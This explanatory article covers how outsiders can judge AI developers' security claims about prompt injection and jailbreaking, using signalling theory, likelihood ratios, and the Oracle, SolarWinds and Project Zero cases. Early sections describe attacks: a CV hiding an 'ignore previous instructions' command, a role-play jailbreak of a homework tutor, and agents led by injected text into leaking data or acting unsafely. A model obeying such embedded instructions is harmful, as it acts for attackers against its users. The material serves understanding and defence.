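# How outsiders should read AI developers' statements about unsolved security problems

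## What a security statement can and cannot tell an outsider

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable to two kinds of attack, prompt injection and jailbreaking. Developers say publicly that they cannot yet reliably stop some of these attacks, but they also publish test results and assurances about how well their products resist them. Customers, journalists and regulators can seldom inspect the model, its safeguards (the training, filters and product limits meant to prevent misuse) or the developer's private tests. They have only the statement, some knowledge of who made it and why, and any information that comes out later.

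### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker instead of its user. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A recruiter asks a model to score whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate's CV contains hidden text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated data as an instruction. Security specialists call this form indirect prompt injection because the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system.

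A jailbreak is an attack in which the user prompts a model to give help that its safeguards exist to block. Suppose a school's AI homework tutor will give hints but not finished answers, and a pupil asks it to play a fictional mathematician who recites the whole solution to exercise 4. If the tutor recites it, the pupil has jailbroken the tutor. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* includes this kind of pretence among its examples. The technique works the same way when the request is for something dangerous.

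People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, has complained (Willison, 2024). Under his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, prompt injection requires an application that joins the developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters in the model itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) also counts some jailbreaks as prompt injection, namely those in which a user's message imitates a source with more authority. A reader of company statements still needs the distinction, because a good result on one attack does not carry over to the other. A model may refuse every dangerous chemistry question and yet forward its user's email because a web page contained an instruction to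 do so.

### Why models cannot keep instructions and data apart

Ordinary software once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before adding the visitor's input, so the database cannot read the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes prompt injection as another case of a single channel carrying both control and data. But the same fix does not work for prompt injection, because natural language has no grammar like SQL's that a parser can use to tell code from data. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts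 the next one.

Developers use special markers to show a model which text comes from the user and which comes from a tool such as a web browser, and they train the model to give the two different authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful practice but says they do not create a hard security boundary.

Ye and colleagues looked inside models to see why. They took identical passages of web text, wrapped them in different role labels, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording stayed the same, the probe could learn only the label's effect. They then tested it on text that read like a user's message but was labelled as tool output. The probe still classified this as user text, with a probability of 79% to 88% in three of the models.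 If the label had determined the result, the probability would have been close to zero. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can take actions, such as running commands) leak data, the attacks worked 2% of the time where the probe found the least confusion about roles and 70% where it found the most. Outsiders can't use a probe on the leading commercial models because they don't have access to the internals, so for those models the explanation is an inference, though a reasonable one.

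The same work distinguishes two ways a model might resist an injection. The model might detect that the text comes from a web page and treat it only as information, whatever the wording, or it might match the text to attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues think current defences mostly rely on this matching. If they are right, a model can score very well on familiar attacks and badly on new ones.

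*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that process instructions and data in one shared space without enforced separation. Successful attacks may still be rare, and the proof does not cover designs that enforce the separation.

### What "unsolved" means

When security researchers call prompt injection unsolved, they mean that defences lower the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that work in a given test, but do not guarantee that every attack will fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update from an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described prompt-injection success rates as declining, but said that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still bypass safeguards around half the time. The next full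 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, described progress on worst-case robustness as slow.

A developer who reports a 7% attack success rate and one who reports 99.9% could be describing the same product, if the first figure is for a single attempt and the second is for a hundred. Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt affects another. If an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, the chance per attempt is about 7%, and the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 99.9%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some targets may resist everything, so this calculation is only an illustration.

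Figures also depend on the test. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) put coding agents in control of physical devices and found that indirect injection worked between 82% and 91% of the time across five settings of OpenAI's GPT-6 generation of models. Across all the attacks and hazards in that test, unsafe outcomes for one of the models, GPT-6 Astra, rose from 72% of episodes at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort. The test is narrow and covers an unusual use, so these figures are not estimates of the rate for an email assistant. They do count against the hope that the problem will fade by itself as models improve.

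Researchers who build defences can be candid about this. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a new way of training models against prompt injection, concedes that "stronger future attacks may defeat our model". It also states that the defence assumes the agent receives explicit labels for trusted and untrusted text, and that it does not cover attacks by the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls most current attempts at separation best-effort heuristics and leaves open whether separation is achievable at all.

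Products that contain a language model can still be usable despite these problems. David C recommends designing on the assumption that the model is "inherently confusable" and limiting what it can do. An assistant that reads strangers' emails but has no way to send anything cannot pass a user's secrets to anyone, even if an attacker controls it completely. So "our model resists injection" is a very different claim from "our agent cannot send a message without the user's click", which an outsider can examine much like ordinary software. Such limits can also fail. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security foundation OWASP, described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands they needed. David C advises buyers to beware of any product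 that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces it.

### Why no observation proves a product secure

An older problem affects all security claims, not only those about AI. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley pointed out that people can see a system fail, but no observation can show that it never will. He had used a six-letter, lower-case password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That does not show the password is safe, because a break-in may still happen. Formal proofs give only limited help, since each rests on assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do.

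One successful attack can refute an assurance that a product is secure, but no number of years without an attack can prove it. Nor can those years refute a warning that the product is insecure, unless the warning gives a time frame. In August 2026 OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications for the third year running, although by recorded incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to fight injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but OWASP could offer the same explanation if the danger were small, and an outsider should notice that a low number of incidents is then no longer evidence against the ranking.

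A security statement should make a narrow claim that specifies the attacker, the number of attempts, the product and the period covered. Such a claim is worth hearing because it can turn out to be false. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends revising security claims after each counterexample, as the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos thought theories should be revised. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) asks researchers to treat safety results as provisional until other teams have tried hard to break them.

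### Admissions, results, assurances and silence

A company that sells an AI email assistant might write, "Instructions hidden in an email can still hijack our assistant." This is an admission, like OpenAI's statement that prompt injection is unsolved. An admission that harms the speaker's own position is called an admission against interest, and people often find it more believable because of that harm. The company might instead publish a measured result, such as "Of 1,000 attacks of the following types, with ten tries each, 14 succeeded." Developers usually publish such figures in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model and gives its test results and known faults. If the company writes, "Our assistant protects you from hidden instructions," it is giving an assurance, because it claims that a defence works but gives the reader nothing to check. Finally, the company may keep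 silent by publishing nothing on the subject, dropping a figure it used to publish, or fixing a flaw without telling anyone it existed.

A single document can contain all of these. A system card may give a figure for the browser product, an assurance for the coding product and no information about the phone app.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have studied for half a century what a listener can learn from someone who knows more and has an interest in the outcome. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the basic cases with a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. A statement is cheap talk when making it carries no direct expense or penalty for the speaker. Suppose Rayco has a demanding job and an easy one, and Sally would be miserable in the one that doesn't match her ability. Then she tells the truth about her ability, and Rayco believes her even though her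 claim is cheap talk. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

Most real speakers share some, but not all, of their listeners' interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models such a speaker, who would like to exaggerate. In the model, the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the listener generally learns more when the two sides' interests are closer.

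Suppose, as an invented example, that a defence's strength can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that the developer wants the customer's estimate to be as close as possible to the true strength plus 0.1. Exact reports wouldn't be credible, because the customer would expect each one to be inflated. But the developer can still honestly use two words, "weak" for anything below 0.3 and "strong" for anything above it. A customer who hears "weak" guesses the middle of that range, 0.15, and one who hears "strong" guesses 0.65. A developer whose defence is at 0.2 wants the customer to guess 0.3. The guess of 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, so the developer honestly says "weak". If the developer wanted to overstate by 0.25 or more, the customer could learn nothing from either word.

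AI developers have mixed interests of this sort. They want customers to think well of a product, but they also suffer when a customer trusts it too much and loses data. An assurance from such a company is therefore informative but imprecise. In the example, "strong" covers seven tenths of the scale. Farrell and Rabin suggest that a listener start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

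Costly statements can tell an outsider more, but only if the cost differs between the kinds of developer the outsider wants to tell apart. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are and pays them according to their education. One group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group a half. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else, so that reaching *y\** raises an applicant's wage by 1. Reaching it costs the less productive group *y\**, so they won't do it if *y\** is more than 1. It costs the more productive group only *y\**/2, so they will do it if *y\** is less than 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, the employer can tell the groups apart perfectly, even though education makes nobody more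 productive in this example.

An employer can learn something from a worker's education only because getting it is harder for one group than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, both would make the same choice. A large advertising campaign doesn't help outsiders tell a company with a good defence from one with a poor defence, because it costs both about the same. Inviting outside experts to attack the product and publish whatever they find is more informative, because the company with the poor defence stands to lose far more by it.

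A signal can also be credible because of what the speaker stands to lose later. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a credible signal as a commitment that the speaker will suffer for breaking, whether politically, financially or in reputation. Reputation matters more for AI developers than for Spence's job applicants, who are in the market too rarely to build one. A company that releases several models a year addresses the same readers repeatedly. How strongly this encourages it to be truthful depends on whether anyone finds out that an earlier statement was false.

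Whether outsiders can check a statement is separate from what the developer gives up by making it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, where the speaker can lie freely, with verifiable disclosure, where the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, and treats them as two ends of a continuum. A measured result that others can repeat is closer to the verifiable end. With such a result, the reader has more reason to worry that the developer left figures out than that it reported false ones.

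### The likelihood ratio

How much a statement tells an outsider about a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the outsider's starting odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a new defence against prompt injection, which counts as holding if fewer than 1 in 100 attacks of a stated kind succeed. An outsider initially gives it a 30% chance of holding, or odds of 3 to 7. The developer then publishes an assurance that the defence holds. Developers publish such assurances 90% of the time when a defence holds and 60% of the time when it does not, because the sales department wants one either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 4.5 to 7 and the probability from 30%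 to about 39%.

Suppose instead that an independent team tests the defence, and that its test passes 90% of defences that hold and 10% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is now 9, so the odds become 27 to 7 and the probability rises to about 79%. Of 1,000 such defences, 300 hold and 700 do not. Developers give assurances for 270 of the defences that hold and 420 of those that do not, so 39% of the assured defences (270 of 690) hold. The test passes the same number that hold but only 70 that do not, so 79% of the defences that pass (270 of 340) hold.

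| What the outsider learns (invented numbers) | If the defence holds | If it does not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it holds, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer gives an assurance | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| The defence passes a demanding independent test | 90% | 10% | 9 | 79% |
| The defence passes an easy independent test | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 44% |
| The defence fails the demanding test | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 5% |

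A good defence is as likely to get a favourable result from the developer's assurance as from a demanding test. The two differ in how often a bad defence also gets one, and readers should try hardest to estimate that rate. Knowing that a test was independent does not settle much, because an independent team that tries only well-known attacks will pass many bad defences. Its verdict is then worth little more than the developer's word.

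A reader also cannot simply multiply the ratios for an assurance and a test together. If the company wrote its assurance because it had seen the test result, the assurance adds no evidence beyond the test. Nobody knows the true percentages for a real developer, and the arithmetic cannot supply them. But doing the arithmetic requires a reader who believes a statement to estimate how often a company in that position would have made it even if it were false.

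An outsider can ask the same five questions about any security statement. First, what exactly did the developer claim, about which product, against which attacks and with how many tries? Second, who could check the claim: anyone with an account, a tester the company chose, or nobody outside the company? Third, what did the developer lose by making the statement, and in particular, would it have lost more if the statement had been false? Fourth, what did the developer leave out, such as an untested product or the number of tries behind a percentage? Fifth, what happened afterwards: did somebody break the product, did an outside test confirm the figure, and did the developer correct the statement or leave it unchanged?

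## Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign and SolarWinds's security statement

Software companies made security claims to win customers long before any of them sold a language model, and in some of the older cases outsiders eventually learned what the claim was based on. In November 2001 the database company Oracle began advertising its newest product as "Unbreakable". SolarWinds, which sells network management software, later gave a far more specific assurance when it published an account of its security practices on its website.

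### What Oracle promised

Larry Ellison, then Oracle's chief executive, introduced the "Unbreakable" slogan at the Comdex trade show. *A Decade of Oracle Security* (Jericho, 2008), a chronology very hostile to the company, reproduces a press report of the speech. Ellison claimed that a customer's application would keep running even if a server or a whole site failed, and that criminals could not break into the database. The advertisements made both claims. *Oracle security claim to be debunked* (The Register, 2002) quotes one that ended, "Oracle9i. Unbreakable. Can't break it. Can't break in."

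In the same week, Mary Ann Davidson, who managed Oracle's security products and became its chief security officer in December, testified to Congress that "there is no bullet proof security". Her remark did Oracle little harm, since it applied equally to every competitor. Still, anyone who saw both statements would have known that Oracle's own expert did not believe the advertisement was literally true. Davidson later told a conference that her first response to the slogan had been "What idiot dreamed this up?", according to IT World Canada.

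### What the certificates covered

When critics objected, Davidson replied that nobody should take the slogan literally. According to The Register, she said it "speaks to" fourteen independent security evaluations of the database and to Oracle's commitment to secure development. She told Salkever (2002), in *Backing Up Oracle's "Unbreakable" Vow*, that the slogan was about "product assurance". In security certification, assurance means confidence from outside examination, so she was using the word more strictly than an advertiser would.

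The evaluations were real, and Oracle had far more of them than its rivals. A company scorecard on the user site Oracle FAQ (2001) lists thirteen for Oracle, one for Microsoft and none for IBM, under American, European, Russian and international schemes. By December the advertised count was fourteen. Steve, a contributor to a mailing list for IBM users, looked up the document behind that count and found certificates for Oracle 7, Trusted Oracle 7 and Oracle 8, with work on Oracle8i still in progress. But the product being advertised was Oracle9i. Oracle's *Common Criteria certifications* dates the evaluation of the 9i database to September 2003, 22 months after Ellison's speech.

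One of these evaluations tested Oracle8i against the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. *Common Criteria Certification Report No. P158* (2001), from the UK IT Security Evaluation and Certification Scheme, records that the database passed at level 4 of 7. Evaluators from the firm Logica visited Oracle's development site and repeated 80% of its security tests, including every test of a new feature. They also wrote their own tests and tried to break in. This was serious work, but they judged the database against a description of its security functions and operating environment that Oracle had written. Oracle claimed that this description met a set of general requirements for database products, which Oracle had also written.

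The evaluators' findings depended heavily on the database's environment. The evaluators assumed trustworthy administrators and a properly secured operating system, and did not consider use on a network connected to the internet. They also left out Oracle's application server, the software that connects a database to a website.

| | What the advertisement told buyers | What the UK scheme certified in August 2001 |
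|---|---|---|
| Product | Oracle9i | Oracle8i, release 8.1.7, on two operating systems |
| Exposure to attackers | "Can't break in" | Use on a network with no connection to a potentially hostile one, such as the internet |
| Web software | No exception | Application server excluded |
| Set-up | No exception | One configuration, which a customer left by installing any patch |
| Remaining flaws | None | A "small probability" that someone would find an exploitable one |

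Under the row on set-up, customers could not install a security fix and still be running the certified product.

The evaluators looked for publicly known flaws and found them in the application server, the web server that Oracle supplied with it, the Java software and a networking protocol. Oracle's instructions for the certified configuration dealt with the protocol, and the other three components were outside that configuration. The evaluators could therefore correctly report that no publicly known flaw applied to what they had certified. A company putting an Oracle database behind a public website would have learned very little from that finding. Oracle had started having its products evaluated in 1990, as eWeek notes, before web applications gave attackers a common route to the database.

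### What David Litchfield found

David Litchfield, a British security researcher, was building a tool to scan Oracle products for weaknesses. In December 2001 he announced a buffer overflow in Oracle's application server. In a buffer overflow, a program accepts more data than it has set aside room for, and the excess can let an attacker take control. By mid-January he had privately reported at least seven more flaws to Oracle and was waiting for the company to fix them.

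Litchfield published in February, when patches or workarounds existed for all the flaws, according to eWeek's *Oracle9i Security Flaws Revealed*. His paper, *Hackproofing Oracle Application Server* (2002), opens by stating that, contrary to Ellison's claims, Oracle 9 "is breakable". He was otherwise quite generous to the company. He called its fourteen evaluations an achievement that left competitors far behind, but noted that Oracle 9 itself had no certificate yet.

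In March CERT/CC (2002), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, listed 19 vulnerabilities from Litchfield's publications. Six were buffer overflows, eight were insecure default settings (including well-known default passwords), four were failures to control access, and one was a failure to check input. Eighteen of the entries name the application server. The other names the database server, where the flaw let a remote attacker run commands without logging in.

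Most of the flaws were in products that the certificates had never covered, which is a fair but incomplete defence of the evaluators. Litchfield told The Register that one of the more serious flaws had been in every version of the database server since at least Oracle 8. If so, it was in the releases that passed evaluation in 2000 and 2001. He later became much more critical of the whole process. O'Reilly's *Independent Security Assessments* gives his example of certified Oracle and IBM products that both had a buffer overflow triggered by a long username. He argued that a product could have all the features evaluators required and still be full of security holes.

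Davidson had also made narrower claims that are easier to compare with the list. In January she told Salkever that every product group had to complete a questionnaire about common security mistakes before shipping. The checks included buffer overflows and forced password changes for default accounts, and Oracle required "100% compliance". Two months later CERT/CC was listing both kinds of mistake. The flawed products were already on sale when she described the tighter rules, so the list does not prove her wrong. But customers could test her claim against products shipped after January 2002. If the same mistakes had kept turning up in those products, that would have been evidence against it.

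### Whether the slogan could have been false

Experts disagreed about whether the slogan was dishonest. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who ran a security company, told The Register that "unbreakable" has a meaning in English and that Oracle was lying. Litchfield accepted Davidson's explanation that the campaign was meant to draw attention to the certificates. For ordinary buyers, Schneier's reading is the better one, because nothing in an advertisement that says "Can't break in" indicates that it refers to an evaluation of an older product kept off the internet. But if Litchfield was right about what Oracle meant, no flaw could have shown the slogan to be false, because a company can be committed to security and still ship 19 vulnerabilities. Oracle would then have run the same advertisement whether the product was good or bad, so seeing it should not have changed a buyer's estimate of the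 product.

Davidson also argued that the boast would make Oracle's software more secure. She told Salkever that it gave Oracle's programmers something to live up to, because no group wanted to be the one that embarrassed the company. The boast also attracted attackers. *Oracle unshakable on unbreakable promise* (Chapman, 2003) reported her figure that probes of Oracle's network rose from 2,000 to 30,000 a week. A vendor with weak software should fear such attention more than one with strong software, so the slogan might look like one of Spence's costly signals.

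Oracle does not seem to have suffered much when the claim failed. Davidson was still defending the slogan in a September 2003 interview, where she also conceded that absolute security was impossible. The probes tested Oracle's own network, which its staff defended, so they are weak evidence of how secure its customers' databases were.

Ellison also told an interviewer in February 2002 that "zero" people had hacked into an Oracle database in the previous ten years. A single break-in would have made this false, but hardly anyone could have found out whether one had happened, because a company that loses data may not notice and has good reason to keep quiet if it does.

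### What SolarWinds told customers

SolarWinds published its Security Statement on its website for customers who wanted to know how the company protected its systems. The statement had none of the boasting of Oracle's campaign. In it, SolarWinds said that it followed a cybersecurity framework from NIST, the US standards agency, built its software under a secure development process, enforced complex passwords, and gave employees only the access their work required.

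In December 2020 SolarWinds announced that attackers had compromised its Orion software. They had hidden malicious code in updates that the company then delivered to thousands of customers, including US government agencies. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces rules on what listed companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. The SEC's announcement, *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* (2023), lists charges of fraud and internal control failures, covering October 2018, when the company listed on the stock market, to the disclosure of the attack.

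In its complaint, the SEC compared the Security Statement with internal documents. In a 2018 presentation, an engineer warned that the company's remote access setup was not very secure and that an intruder could do more or less anything before SolarWinds noticed. Brown's presentations from 2018 and 2019 described the company's critical assets as very vulnerable and access to its critical systems as inappropriate. The SEC also alleged that SolarWinds routinely gave employees administrator rights they did not need and failed to enforce its password rules.

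### What the court kept and what it dismissed

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim about the Security Statement proceed against both the company and Brown. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The SEC's Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds*, he found that the SEC had adequately alleged that the statement misled readers by presenting access controls and passwords as strong when internal communications suggested otherwise. SolarWinds had written the page for customers, but investors could read it too.

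He dismissed the claims about blog posts, podcasts and press releases in which the company had praised its own commitment to security. Courts call such praise puffery, meaning talk too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. To prove fraud, the SEC needed a misleading statement that mattered to investors. An internal audit can show that a specific statement such as "We give employees only the access they need" is false. A memo listing a company's security failures would not disprove its claim to care deeply about security, because people can care about something and still do it badly. Davidson's account of "Unbreakable" as a commitment would put Oracle's slogan in the same category as these general claims.

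The judge also dismissed the claims about SolarWinds's warnings to investors, its first announcements of the attack, and its accounting and disclosure controls. He considered the warnings sufficient because the company's formal filings had said that its systems were vulnerable to attack and that a breach could do it serious harm. A general warning that attackers may succeed looks like an admission against interest, but it can also protect the company that makes it if investors sue after an attack. A company would therefore be wise to publish one whether its security is excellent or terrible.

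At this stage, the judge had to assume that the SEC's factual allegations were true and decide whether they would amount to fraud, so his ruling does not establish what happened. SolarWinds disputed the allegations. In April 2025 it asked him to decide the remaining claim in its favour without a trial, and said the case had become "a face-saving exercise" for the SEC, as Law360 reported. In July the two sides told the court they had agreed to settle.

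In November, however, the SEC dropped the case. The parties agreed in SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) to dismiss it with prejudice, so the SEC cannot sue again over the same conduct. Neither side paid the other's costs, and the defendants gave up any claims against the agency. The SEC cited its discretion and added in SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025) quotes a SolarWinds spokesperson as saying the company was "clearly delighted".

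The law firm Freshfields found the reversal striking. The SEC had earlier indicated that it would go to trial. Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds* calls it highly unusual that the SEC's new enforcement director personally signed the filing in place of the lawyers who had run the case. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false, so outsiders can't treat the dismissal as a finding that it was accurate. The internal warnings are still evidence against the statement, although the SEC chose which ones to quote.

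### How much weight a specific claim deserves

These cases support giving more weight to a claim specific enough to be proved false than to a superlative. A company takes almost no risk by calling itself committed to security. If it describes its access controls as strict when it knows they are poor, an employee, an intruder or a court may expose the lie.

The difference in risk may be small, though. If the SEC's allegations were right, SolarWinds kept an inaccurate description on its website for years. Customers could not inspect the company's passwords or administrator accounts, and the internal documents became public only because a major attack led to a lawsuit. A specific claim about something only the company can see deserves less weight than one that outsiders can test.

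US regulators have since acted against AI firms over testable claims, using ordinary consumer-protection law. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised an order against IntelliVision, which had claimed that nobody could trick its facial-recognition software with a photograph or video of a person. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this. In April the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. That precise figure was easy to check, and the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, barely better than chance if half the texts are by humans. Both companies settled, so no court examined the allegations. But the FTC did not have to show that either company had meant to deceive anyone, since an advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim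 before making it.

A cautious company might conclude that it is safer to say less. Morrison Foerster's lesson from the SolarWinds ruling is that companies must keep detailed security statements accurate and current. A company can also avoid the risk by deleting the details and keeping the praise, which the same ruling treats as harmless. Even a careful company with good security has some reason to do this, because someone has to keep the page accurate through every reorganisation and new product. If good and bad companies both retreat to "we take security seriously", readers can no longer use the absence of detail to tell them apart. The end of the SolarWinds case may have eased the pressure to say less a little, but it also made false statements look less risky.

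Large enough customers can push vendors to have their products independently evaluated. From July 2002, the US government required agencies dealing with national security to buy only independently evaluated products. In CRN's *Oracle Exec Clarifies Finer Points of 'Unbreakable' Campaign*, Davidson said that Oracle's evaluations gave it an edge in that market. Oracle had just completed its fifteenth evaluation and later had its 9i database certified. Its application server, where Litchfield had found most of the flaws, received its first Common Criteria certificate in May 2006.

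## Project Zero's 90-day deadline and the history of coordinated disclosure

David Litchfield handled the Oracle flaws through what security researchers now call coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed date. Litchfield didn't have to wait, and Oracle would have had little reason to hurry if he had been willing to wait indefinitely. Researchers eventually found that they could put pressure on vendors by naming the publication date in advance, because a vendor gains little by denying a flaw if it knows the details will be published on day 90.

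### Early attempts to agree on rules

CERT/CC, the centre that later catalogued Litchfield's findings, opened in 1988 after a worm disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet. At first it passed reports to vendors and generally published only when they had a fix, so a vendor could keep a flaw secret by not fixing it. Researchers who lost patience posted full details of flaws, often with working attack code, on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. In 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish 45 days after a report, whether or not a patch existed. That year a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote RFPolicy, which gave vendors five working days to answer a report before the finder could go public.

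Microsoft thought the publication of security flaws had gone too far. Scott Culp, who managed its security response centre, listed five recent worms, including Code Red and Nimda, in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (October 2001). Each worm used a flaw for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and some copied the published code down to the file names. Culp accepted that researchers should tell the public which products a flaw affected and how to protect them, but he objected to publishing instructions for exploiting it. He also warned that if openness led to attacks, vendors "will have no choice but to find other ways to protect their customers", which readers could take as a threat to admit less.

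Culp's evidence was sound but limited, because vendors had patched the flaws before the worms appeared, in some cases a year earlier. The worms were therefore evidence against publishing attack code while many users are still unpatched, but they could not show what happens when a researcher exposes a vendor that refuses to fix anything. According to The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), large companies and security vendors welcomed the essay and nearly everyone else panned it. eWeek's editorial *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes.

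In February 2002 Steve Christey of the research organisation MITRE and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake tried to write disclosure rules that both vendors and the people who found flaws in their products could accept. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002), their draft, required a vendor to acknowledge a report within 7 days and try to fix the flaw within 30, or explain why it couldn't. The vendor could then ask the finder to hold back the details for up to 30 more days while customers installed the fix. The finder was supposed to grant extensions to any vendor acting in good faith, but even a slow vendor could nearly always claim to be acting in good faith.

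Within about a month, they withdrew the draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* (Fisher, 2002) reported that the people in charge of the task force's security work thought disclosure rules fell outside its mission, and that some critics thought the wording let vendors discourage disclosure. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 followed in 2014. It advises vendors on receiving reports and publishing advisories but sets no fixed deadline.

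### How the 90-day rule works

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for unknown flaws in widely used software, whoever makes it. For more than a decade, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team therefore gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details.

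Under the version in force from 2021 until November 2026, known as "90+30", a researcher sent the vendor a technical description of the flaw and a notice of the deadline. If the vendor released a fix within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix, to give users time to install it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw that is fixed on day 47 and published on day 77. If there was no fix by day 90, Project Zero published that day. A vendor that promised a fix within the next 14 days could get a grace period, and the details then came out on day 120. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had 7 days instead of 90.

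If a vendor replied that the report was wrong or that it would not fix the flaw, Project Zero published the details immediately, with its own assessment of the reply. As with Spence's signals, this makes a denial more informative, because publication does a vendor almost no harm if the flaw is harmless but gives attackers a way into its product if it is not.

The team has changed its mind several times about what should happen when a vendor fixes a flaw early. The table uses the example of a flaw that the vendor fixes on day 40.

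| Policy from | Details public if the fix comes on day 40 | Details public if no fix comes |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Soon after day 40 | Day 90 |
| January 2020 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| 2021 | Day 70 | Day 90 |
| 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| 3 January 2028 | Day 30, ten days before the fix | Day 30 |

### How many flaws vendors fix in time

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero's public tracker listed 2,131 flaws under the deadline as either new or fixed, and the team had published 95 of them without a patch. Google Project Zero calculates from these figures that vendors fixed 95.5% in time. The team introduced the 14-day grace period in February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, which makes the rate 96.9% with the grace period and about 85% without it. Both rates exclude reports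 that vendors refused to act on, which the tracker labels differently. Outsiders can find this out because Project Zero publishes the counts and, eventually, the reports.

Google has extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The best known is Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor design flaws, which took 216 days.

It is harder to tell whether the deadline made vendors faster. Project Zero reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But it chose these two examples, and the whole industry was spending more on security in those years. The 2020 change was a better test. The team began holding back details until day 90 even when a fix came early, hoping to encourage quicker and more thorough patches. According to The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period*, Tim Willis of Project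 Zero said that patch times did not shift significantly. That is evidence against the value of adjusting the rule's details, but not against having a deadline, since vendors faced one both before and after the change.

### The economics of a deadline

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, presents a model in which a vendor left to itself patches later than would be best for society, because its customers bear much of the harm from attacks.

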